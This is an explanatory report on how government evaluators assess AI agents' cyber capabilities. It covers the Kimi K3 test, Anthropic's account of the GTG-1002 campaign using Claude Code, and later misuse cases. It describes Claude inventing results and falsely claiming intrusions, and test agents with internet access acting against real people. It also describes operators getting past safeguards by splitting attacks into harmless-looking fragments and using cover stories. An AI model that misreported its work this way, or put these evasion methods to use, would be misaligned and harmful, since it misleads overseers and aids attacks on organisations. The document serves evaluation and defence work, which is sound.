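# What government evaluators need from assessments of AI agents' capabilities

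## What government evaluators do and how an AI agent is tested

Government evaluators of artificial intelligence are public bodies that test advanced AI models and report their findings to ministers, other agencies and the companies that built the models. The first opened in 2023. Much of their work now concerns AI agents. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through many steps towards a goal with little human direction.

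Governments want to know what AI agents can do, and the published tests focus heavily on cyberattacks, which involve finding weaknesses in software, breaking into networks and moving through them. A test of what a model or agent can do is called a capability assessment, and one done before the model's public release is also called a pre-deployment evaluation.

### The evaluating bodies

The UK opened its AI Security Institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. Its stated mission is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by ...". Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. They say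 its main weakness is that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on goodwill.

The American body has had three names. The Department of Commerce set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, inside its standards institute, NIST, after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), dated 28 October, uses the new name and describes the centre as "recently renamed". The federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general, although some experts find the phrase more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence'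 means for the Pentagon* (2026). The centre's evaluations up to the summer of 2026 carry the name CAISI.

The centre's tasks have hardly changed with its latest name. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the one in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre negotiates voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It assesses foreign models too, including for hidden backdoors. It also has the diplomatic task of guarding American technology against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome.

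In the European Union, the AI Office is responsible for this work. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, and it has legal powers over developers that AISI lacks.

Evaluators compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The Network runs joint tests and writes guidance, and the UK is its coordinator in 2026.

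### What the results are for

France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises testers short of time or money to first settle which decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports this advice.

Evaluators mostly advise developers on release. The US institute planned from the start to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The company then decides what to do. The useful findings are often about safeguards, the technical measures a developer adds to stop people getting dangerous help from a model. Testers who get past a safeguard can show the developer the weakness.

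Early results can also give defenders more time. If evaluators learn privately that an agent can exploit a certain kind of flaw, the owners of exposed systems can begin repairs before the model is on sale. AISI works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use the same abilities. Governments also buy AI themselves, and NIST reports that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement.

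A purchasing office needs to know how an agent typically performs, whereas an official weighing the danger of a release needs to know the most it could do when a skilled person uses it. NAAIMES's first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends average accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

### Why a chatbot quiz is not enough

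The cheapest way to test a model is a quiz with hundreds of questions and automatic marking. A quiz measures what a model knows, but gives little evidence of whether the model can use that knowledge over a long job, where each step depends on the result of the last and the model has to notice and correct wrong commands. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, define agent evaluations as those in which the model uses tools in a feedback loop, over many turns, to solve a complex problem.

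*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of the Network turned chatbot questions into tasks for agents. They changed "how can I do this" to "do this for me" and supplied simulated tools. The tasks concerned fraud and leaks of private information, and an agent passed if it behaved safely. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. Even in the most favourable combinations of model and risk, AISI reported, the rate reached only 60 to 70%, against about 99% in an earlier exercise with conversational tasks. The two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, so the size of the drop means little, but it is still a reason not to treat a chatbot's good record as evidence about an agent.

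### One test from start to finish

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the result a week after the model came out and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing its weights, the file of numbers that lets anyone run the model on their own machines. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a convenient example because it gives most of the test settings.

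Evaluators first decide what to measure, in this case how far the model could get through an attack on its own, and then choose a suitable task. Smaller cyber tasks, called capture-the-flag tasks, are self-contained security puzzles that the agent solves by finding a hidden piece of data. Larger ones, called cyber ranges, are simulated computer networks in which an agent can attempt an attack of many steps. The institutes' tests of Kimi K3 included a range with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

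The agent then needs containment, the technical limits that keep it away from real systems and people during a test. Containment can fail. In 2026, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents with internet access acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

A model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. It runs the commands the model writes and returns the results so the model can decide what to do next. Seah and colleagues used a simple scaffold that offered a choice of tools and instructed the model to plan before using one and to reflect on the results of earlier calls.

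Much of an evaluator's work is elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance through tools, prompts, budget and repeated attempts. Too little elicitation makes a capable model look weak, but an evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompts to suit the test tasks gets a score that holds only for those tasks. NAAIMES therefore recommends splitting the tasks into three sets: a handful for first experiments, 70 to 80% for tuning, and 20 to 30% that nobody looks at until the final measurement. The guidance covers automated tests in general and leaves some agent-specific problems, such as scaffold design, to other documents. Its three-way split suits a benchmark of many small puzzles better than one built around a single large network.

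The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write in a run, which is one complete attempt at the task. A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. The budget also measures computing cost. Kimi K3 had 100 million tokens per run. AISI has found that raising such caps changes the capability it measures, so a score means little unless the reader knows the budget.

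Evaluators need to run a test more than once because a model's output varies between attempts, even with the randomness setting at zero. In ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole path once. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable completed the path in six and seven of their ten attempts.

If an agent succeeds once in ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate extends from under 1% to about 45%. The choice of statistic matters as much as this uncertainty. An agent that succeeds in 10% of runs has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten runs. The 65% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying, and a report that gave only the 10% figure would make the agent look less dangerous than it is.

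On a range, evaluators score an agent largely by counting the steps it has completed. For tasks with no answer that a program can check, they often use another model as a judge and compare a sample of its verdicts with those of people. In the Network's joint exercise, two judge models and human annotators assessed the agent's entire run, from the original instruction through each tool call to the final output.

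Evaluators also read transcripts, the records of everything an agent wrote and did in each run, because these can show that a score is misleading. Hamin and Edelman found runs in which an agent had "solved" a security puzzle by looking up the answer on the internet. Transcripts of failed runs are just as useful, since they can show that the agent failed because of a misread instruction, a refusal or a broken tool rather than a lack of skill.

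Officials ultimately receive a report. NAAIMES wants it to include the purpose of the test, the settings, whether safeguards were on and how uncertain the figures are. A public version can't include everything. AISI notes that Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible while withholding sensitive test data and ways around safeguards.

### Capability, propensity and risk

The Kimi K3 test measured capability, which is what an agent can do when someone directs it and equips it well. Propensity is what a model tends to do, such as whether it breaks a rule when that would be convenient. The likelihood of real-world harm depends on both, and also on who can obtain the model, what safeguards are in place, and how well the targets defend themselves.

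UK AISI and CAISI judge that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has directed it to and given it initial access. They add that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that its designers had deliberately included an attack path. The more capable models are also not necessarily the more dangerous ones. The American models scored higher than Kimi K3, but their safeguards were switched off for the test and are on in the versions sold to the public. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot had announced that anyone would be able to download the model.

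Evaluators can unintentionally mix up the categories. In the joint exercise on fraud and data leaks, an agent given an ambiguous task failed if it acted unsafely or could not use the tools. Poor tool use may therefore explain some of the low pass rate.

Developers and governments set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards or review. A model can cross a threshold without having harmed anybody. To better estimate actual risk, evaluators also run uplift studies, which measure how much more a person can do with a model than without it. NIST is taking comments on draft guidance for these studies until 22 February 2027.

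### Access by agreement

To test a closed model before release and without its safeguards, an evaluator needs the developer's help. The US institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements provided for access to each company's major new models before and after release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

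Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not break down the total by company or type of test.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. One common safeguard is the cyber classifier, a filter run by the developer that blocks dangerous cyber requests or outputs. When a classifier stops a run, the evaluator learns that the filter works but not what the model could have done. Safeguards-off testing disables these filters to measure the model's underlying capability, which matters if an attacker finds a way around them.

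The May 2026 agreements also allow tests in classified settings, although CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified ones. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts CAISI convenes from several agencies.

Britain's arrangements are similar. Its government has memoranda of understanding with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all of which include commitments to work with AISI. AISI also announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day as the American one. In both countries, companies give this access voluntarily, and outsiders cannot always see the terms. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 and had still not published it in September.

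## The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code

Tests on simulated networks do not show how an AI agent performs against real organisations. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which describes an operation in which hackers used Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September, judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, and named the group GTG-1002. The company believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run mostly without human intervention.

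### Targets and results

The attackers targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of intrusions, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) puts the number at up to four. The attackers stole sensitive information in some of these intrusions. Anthropic did not name the victims.

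Some accounts did not separate attempted breaches from successful ones. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but that is the number it targeted. At a congressional hearing in December 2025, Representative Seth Magaziner called the campaign the first known AI-powered cyberattack on the United States. Anthropic had told The Wall Street Journal that the group had not breached any part of the US government, and would not say whether it had tried to. Anthropic's written testimony, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), refers to foreign governments and global companies.

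Four intrusions out of 30 targets would be a success rate of 13%. Evaluators can't compare that rate with a test score, because Anthropic interrupted the campaign, the targets' defences presumably varied, and the company did not publish how many attempts the operators made on each target.

### How people and the agent divided the work

Before attacking anyone, the operators built a framework, which government testers would call a scaffold. It split each attack into small jobs, passed them to several copies of Claude, tracked progress and collected the results. The copies worked mostly with freely available security-testing software, and Anthropic found little custom malware. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the operation and took intensive human work.

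The attacks then went through six stages.

| Stage | The agent's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and started the work |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Reviewed the results |
| Breaking in | Looked for weaknesses, tested them and exploited them after approval | Approved the move to a live attack |
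| Moving through the network | Collected login details and worked out where they gave access | Reviewed the details and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented the operation throughout | Used the records to resume work or hand it over |

In a shorter post under the same title, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. The full report gives times for two examples. In a break-in, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the theft of a database, the agent worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. By these figures, people accounted for between 1% and 14% of the total working time, not counting the time they spent building the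 framework.

Anthropic's best-known estimate is that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work. The company inferred this from the speed of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity, and did not publish the underlying count. The percentage refers to "tactical operations" in the full report but to the campaign in the shorter post. A campaign also includes choosing targets and building the framework, so an official who read only the shorter post could easily underestimate how much people did.

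The shorter post also originally gave the peak rate as thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing instructions, so it shows that the operation was automated, but not how good the agent's decisions were.

### Detection

Anthropic runs several automated systems that look for misuse, including cyber classifiers. One of these systems prompted a human investigation within two weeks of the first offensive activity the company could confirm. Over the next ten days, staff worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic later improved its classifiers and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks early.

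Two weeks is a long time in an operation like this, since the agent in the published example of a break-in went from its first scan to exploring the internal network in a few hours. Magaziner asked at the House hearing why detection had taken so long. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, answered that the operators had hidden where their activity came from, divided the attack into parts that looked harmless, and deceived the model about the purpose of the work. Magaziner thought a request to look for vulnerabilities should itself raise an alarm, but defenders make the same request when they check their own systems, so a filter that blocked all such requests would also obstruct legitimate security work.

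Anthropic could see the campaign only because the operators used its service. Graham argued in his written testimony that this visibility was a strategic advantage for the United States, and that attackers using equally good Chinese models would be much harder to spot. The same problem arises with any capable model that attackers can download and run on their own machines, because the developer cannot notice the activity or close the accounts. This makes assessment before release more important.

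### Findings the agent invented

Claude often overstated what it had achieved and sometimes made up results. Anthropic found that Claude had reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude would also claim to have entered an internal system when it had not. The operators therefore had to check its results, which slowed them down. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

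The company did not publish an error rate. Its report uses only the words "frequently" and "occasionally", so readers can't tell whether one finding in three was false or one in fifty.

Even a modest error rate matters in a long attack, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose an attack has ten such steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the steps as independent. The agent would complete the attack in about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰). If a person caught every failure and had the agent retry once, the success rate would rise to 99% per step and about 90% for the whole attack (0.99¹⁰). A few minutes of human review can therefore raise the success rate far more than their share of the working time suggests.

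Because agents can falsely report success, an agent's claim that it has broken into a system is weak evidence that it did. Evaluators have to score the test by checking the system itself or the transcript.

These failures occurred with the models available in September 2025. By the time of the Kimi K3 test in July 2026, the most reliable American models finished a long simulated attack in most of their attempts, without an operator correcting them. Governments shouldn't expect agents' unreliability to keep protecting them from attacks.

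### The dispute over Anthropic's account

The most practical complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as the tools used or the addresses of the attacker's computers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without these, defenders could not tell whether they too had been victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders already knew how to detect them.

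Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it had information-sharing agreements with. Graham later testified that the recipients included other leading AI developers. Those organisations could then look for the attackers, which answers part of the complaint, but independent researchers still could not check the account. According to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026), Anthropic did publish indicators in a September 2026 report on later misuse, which security experts largely welcomed.

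Critics also saw the report as an advertisement for Anthropic's own product. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Anthropic had a political interest in the case too. In his testimony, Graham used it to argue for giving CAISI a permanent legal basis, sharing threat intelligence more closely, and limiting chip exports to China. But the report also contains much that a sales document would leave out. The attackers got past Anthropic's safeguards and broke into several organisations before the company stopped them, and its model gave them invented findings.

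The argument about autonomy was partly about wording. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, Dan Tentler, cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the 80 to 90% estimate and wanted to see logs. Klein himself told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) uses the phrase "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which fits the published evidence better than Anthropic's description of an attack largely without human intervention.

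Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, raised a more substantial objection. She gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but noted that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated, which the attackers could have done with standard tools, how often people had stepped in, or how reliable the results were. The later testimony did not provide this information.

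Anthropic attributed the campaign to China based on the infrastructure that the operators used to hide their access, the overlap between the targets and known Chinese interests, and a work schedule that matched Chinese office hours and national holidays. Klein said he could not disclose everything. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation and said that tracing cyberattacks is complex. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could have used a private one, and hypothesized that the hackers wanted publicity.

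SC Media notes that the security community typically looks for technical indicators, third-party validation and statements from government agencies to support claims of this kind. Anthropic gave its account under oath at the House hearing, which brought out new details but no independent evidence about the attacks. Some later writers nevertheless treat the matter as settled. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) says the campaign answered a previously theoretical question, but cites only Anthropic for the facts.

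Anthropic had access to the records, notified victims and gave sworn testimony, so the campaign probably took place broadly as described. Exactly how the work was divided between the AI and its human operators is much less certain. A government could rely on the case as evidence that skilled attackers find AI agents useful, but it should not treat the 80 to 90% figure as a measured level of autonomy.

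### What the case asks of an assessment

An assessment meant to anticipate such a campaign has to include long tasks, because Claude kept track of operations over several days and used what it learned about a network to decide where to go next. Cyber ranges (simulated networks) suit this better than separate security puzzles, which don't show whether an agent can recover from a false finding several stages later.

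Testers also need a realistic scaffold. The operators put their effort into connecting an existing model to existing tools, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. A capability threshold that required an agent to invent a new kind of attack would have missed this campaign. Evaluators should report how much work went into their scaffold, because a well-funded state group may spend months building one, and testers with two weeks may produce a much weaker one.

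The case also shows why evaluators need to test people and agents together. Graham gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. A test of the agent alone cannot measure that gain, and an uplift study can measure it only with the right comparison group. Easterly's objection suggests comparing skilled operators who have an agent with equally skilled operators who have conventional automation. Comparing the first group with people who had no tools would credit the agent with gains that ordinary software already provides.

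Anthropic warned that less experienced and less well-funded groups could now potentially carry out similar attacks. That may be true, but this campaign is poor evidence for it, because the company described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and people did the hardest part of the work. Testing the claim would require a separate study of novices.

Splitting an attack into harmless-looking tasks creates a different problem for tests of safeguards. Evaluators often check whether a model refuses a dangerous request, but in this campaign each copy of Claude received only a fragment of the attack, and the operators spread the fragments over many accounts. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that content filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request and are far less effective when harm emerges from a long sequence of actions.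 They add that external evaluations at set intervals are poorly suited to detecting misuse that unfolds over time.

A model could therefore pass every refusal test and still be useful to an attacker who divides up the work. To test for this, evaluators would have to run a complete simulated campaign across separate sessions and accounts, with the developer's monitoring switched on, and record how far it gets before anyone notices. They would also need to repeat the run with safeguards off for comparison.

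## Other reports of AI agents used in cyberattacks, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a large attack carried out with Claude Code, three months before the company disclosed the espionage campaign. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described several more. The two reports cover criminals, a Russian-linked spy group, a team that included students, and a lone political activist.

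### Six cases

The codes in the table are Anthropic's labels for the attackers. All the cases after the first fall between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Attacker | Targets | The agent's part | People's part | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist, mid-2025 (GTG-2002) | At least 17 organisations, including government bodies, health care and emergency services | Scanned for weak points, stole data, judged its value and drafted ransom notes | Wrote standing instructions and a cover story about authorised security testing | Theft of medical, financial and government data, with ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000 |
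| Russian-linked spies (GTG-20006) | More than 20 organisations, mostly government, diplomatic and defence bodies in Ukraine and Europe | Set up deceptive emails, ran parts of the break-ins, sorted stolen data and rebuilt malware that security products had caught | Directed the break-ins and refined the agents' instructions | Mail from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
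| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective (GTG-50014) | Software providers and their customers, an airline, a retail chain and an energy company | Explored victims' systems and extracted data in bulk | Set general goals and demanded payment | Data from about 200 customers of one provider and over a terabyte from another company |
| Chinese-speaking team in Changsha (GTG-10007) | About 50 organisations, including foreign governments | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock and scouted networks | Built the automated workflows and took part in break-ins | Break-ins at two companies and citizen records from a Southeast Asian agency |
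| Russian-speaking criminal (GTG-50020) | Hotel-booking and finance platforms, then about 30 AI companies | Probed systems and checked which findings gave access | Chose targets and set the scope of each attack | 26 gigabytes from one victim and an AI vendor's access keys |
| French-speaking activist, spring 2026 (GTG-50029) | European political parties, media, think tanks and their suppliers | Scouted targets, reviewed code and helped exploit an unknown flaw | Worked alone and assigned the agents' tasks | At least four websites breached and about 140,000 records taken, including people's political opinions |

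Anthropic is the main source for every row. The Russian case has the best outside support. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft described one of the spies' methods, which was to break into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi in order to reach particular guests. Anthropic also found its evidence consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, as Martin notes. The outside reporting supports the account of the attacks, but only Anthropic had the records of what its model did in them.

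The extortion case relies more on Anthropic's own account. The Japan Times (2025) wrote that the scheme had affected at least 17 organisations, while Anthropic wrote "potentially affecting" in its summary. The summary also mentions demands above $500,000, but the detailed account gives that figure as the maximum. The ransom note and attack summaries printed in the report are simulations. Anthropic did not say whether any victim paid.

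### Labour, skill and speed

In most of the operations described in the September 2026 report, agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. The 2025 extortionist delegated even more, letting Claude study the victims' finances to set a suitable ransom and decide which data to take, a decision the operators in the espionage campaign had kept for themselves.

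One ShinyHunters affiliate collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, the attackers started with a single stolen token and gained full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The operators often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI.

Anthropic concluded that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. CyberScoop (2026) similarly wrote that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a related warning from Google.

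The cases are better evidence that AI saves labour than that it replaces skill. CyberScoop attributed the Chinese flaw-hunting operation to undergraduates, but Anthropic identified only two of the operators as students, and one team member had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job. The French-speaking activist worked alone but had built a custom scanning tool, so neither case shows what a beginner could do.

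Attackers can now download scaffolds that reproduce much of what the spies of 2025 had to build themselves. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that only well-funded groups will have good scaffolds. A sensible test of novices would give them a public scaffold rather than a bare chatbot.

The criminal who attacked AI companies wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen ways to get it, all of which failed. Anthropic reports that several groups have sought restricted models through vendors, evaluators and programmes for trusted users. A government body that tests unreleased models with their safeguards off has the kind of access these groups want, so it has to protect its own systems as well as contain the agents.

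### A larger sample of misuse

Anthropic chose its published cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader set of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compares each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and records 13,873 observations across 482 techniques.

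Most of these people used AI to prepare attacks. About 69% of the accounts used it to develop tools such as malware, and 84% sought help avoiding detection. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 averaged 56 out of 100 on the study's risk scale, compared with 47 for the whole sample.

The scale gives up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and evasiveness, 35 for what the model could contribute, and 30 for actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of this rise. Claude itself graded the attackers' technical skill, which is a weakness in the method, but removing that part of the score barely changed the ranking.

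The study also concludes that more attackers are using AI. Its sample cannot establish that, because the researchers chose only accounts that Anthropic had already caught and that had enough detail to analyse.

Its most useful result for test design is that the group behind the November 2025 campaign received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The group stood out because its agent linked many stages of an attack and decided what to do next, which the ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for. An assessment that only checked for individual techniques could therefore miss the ability that made the campaign dangerous.

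### Attacks missing from the record

A developer sees only what happens on its own service, so Anthropic's reports contain little about attackers who use Gemini or ChatGPT. Claude may be prominent in the published cases partly because of how much detail Anthropic discloses. Martin found more in-depth analysis of individual campaigns in Anthropic's September 2026 report than in OpenAI's comparable work.

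Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. According to its subtitle, agentic threat activity has crossed "a significant threshold". Google's shorter announcement, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), describes a shift towards autonomous attacks while promoting a Google security product. These reports suggest that the trend extends beyond Claude, although Google also has a commercial interest in reporting it.

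When attackers run a model on their own computers, investigators may still find traces on the victim's network, but these may not show that an AI agent was involved, let alone which model it used. This problem will matter more as models with downloadable weights improve.

Stolen access obscures who is using a service, even when the service is monitored. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign on other people's access keys, so the traffic appeared to come from legitimate customers. Anthropic also found a reseller that advertised cheap Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, so a criminal who believes that an attack used Claude may be wrong.

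Known cases are a biased sample because they exclude attackers who avoid detection. If half of all attackers were careful, and a developer caught 80% of the careless ones but only 20% of the careful ones, careful attackers would make up only a fifth of the cases the developer could publish. These figures are invented, but the same kind of bias affects any collection of banned accounts.

Failed attempts also go mostly uncounted, and Martin notes that Anthropic gives no overall figure for the misuse it detects. Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate or say how common these attacks are. A developer also can't always confirm an attack's results. For example, Anthropic writes that the ShinyHunters affiliates "claimed" they could control electric-vehicle chargers in people's homes.

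A government can use such evidence to establish that a kind of misuse occurs, but can't conclude from an absence of cases that it is rare.

### From real attacks to tests

Developers use evidence of misuse to build threat models, which describe who might attack, what they want and which steps they must complete. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to identify the steps where AI would help an attacker most, match those steps to capability tests and update the analysis as attackers change their methods.

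*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), an early and detailed effort by a team at Google DeepMind, starts from over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued the attempts, which involved attackers from more than 20 countries.

The team divided an attack into seven standard stages. An attacker scouts the target, prepares tools, delivers them, exploits a weakness, installs a foothold, controls it remotely and finally steals data or does other damage. The researchers selected seven typical attack patterns, including phishing and the use of previously unknown flaws, and looked for the stages that had traditionally held attackers back. They considered how much time, labour and specialist knowledge an attack requires, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets.

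An AI agent helps an attacker more when it speeds up a bottleneck. If finding a software flaw takes 80 of the 100 hours an attack requires, for example, an agent that halves the work on that stage saves 40 hours, while halving a five-hour stage saves only two and a half. Two models with the same overall test score could therefore differ greatly in how much they help a real attacker.

Rodriguez and colleagues worked with outside partners to write 50 new capture-the-flag tasks aimed at these bottlenecks. Using new tasks reduced the risk that the model had seen the answers in training. Some tasks involved finding and exploiting a flaw in a single system, some required the agent to avoid detection, and others involved a small simulated network. The agent could use a command line but could run only 30 commands per attempt.

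The team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12 of the 50 tasks at least once. It solved both of the trivial tasks, six of the eight easy ones and four of the 28 medium ones. The paper reports no success on the 12 hard tasks, although its list of solved tasks labels one as hard. The success rate across 1,270 attempts was 16%.

The model solved 40% of the tasks on avoiding detection and 30% of those on developing malware, but only 11% of those on gathering information and 6% of those on exploiting flaws. It often made small errors in long sequences of commands or kept repeating generic approaches. The researchers concluded that it could neither carry out a complete attack nor significantly assist a high-impact one.

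They had proposed to measure how much AI reduced the effort needed for each stage, for instance by comparing its completion times with those of people or conventional tools. They mainly reported solve rates, and used these to judge where AI might reduce effort. A solve rate can show that an agent can do a task, but not how many hours it saves a skilled attacker.

The scores are now out of date, since agents completed much longer attacks in the Kimi K3 test. Real attackers have also moved into the area where Gemini 2.0 Flash was weakest. The Changsha team's workflow for one class of network equipment produced more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in one month.

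The evidence behind the tests has also changed. Google's examples from the original 12,000 attempts are mostly of people asking for research, code or more persuasive emails. Many of the attackers in the 2026 cases had agents do the work directly. New tests based on the old catalogue of attempts would give too much weight to advice and too little to long attacks.

Rodriguez and colleagues warned in their framework that existing tests paid too little attention to how AI could help attackers avoid detection and keep their access. This was one of their main warnings, and it has held up well. The Russian-linked spies later automated much of that work with agents that checked whether security products had caught their malware and then modified it. Cyber ranges without active defenders cannot properly measure an agent's ability to avoid detection.

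Dividing an attack into stages can also hide the benefit of connecting them. An agent that is only average at each stage may still be valuable if it carries information from one to the next without waiting for a person. The DeepMind tasks included simulated networks partly for this reason.

Evidence of misuse can also help correct a threshold that focuses on the wrong attackers. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' thresholds mostly concern help for low-skilled attackers and attacks that run without human intervention, and generally do not address highly skilled groups. But in both the November 2025 campaign and the Russian case, suspected state hackers directed agents.

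Besides studying past attacks, evaluators need tests of abilities that no attacker is yet known to have used. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, so the published cases show what attackers did with weaker ones.

### Advice from national cyber agencies

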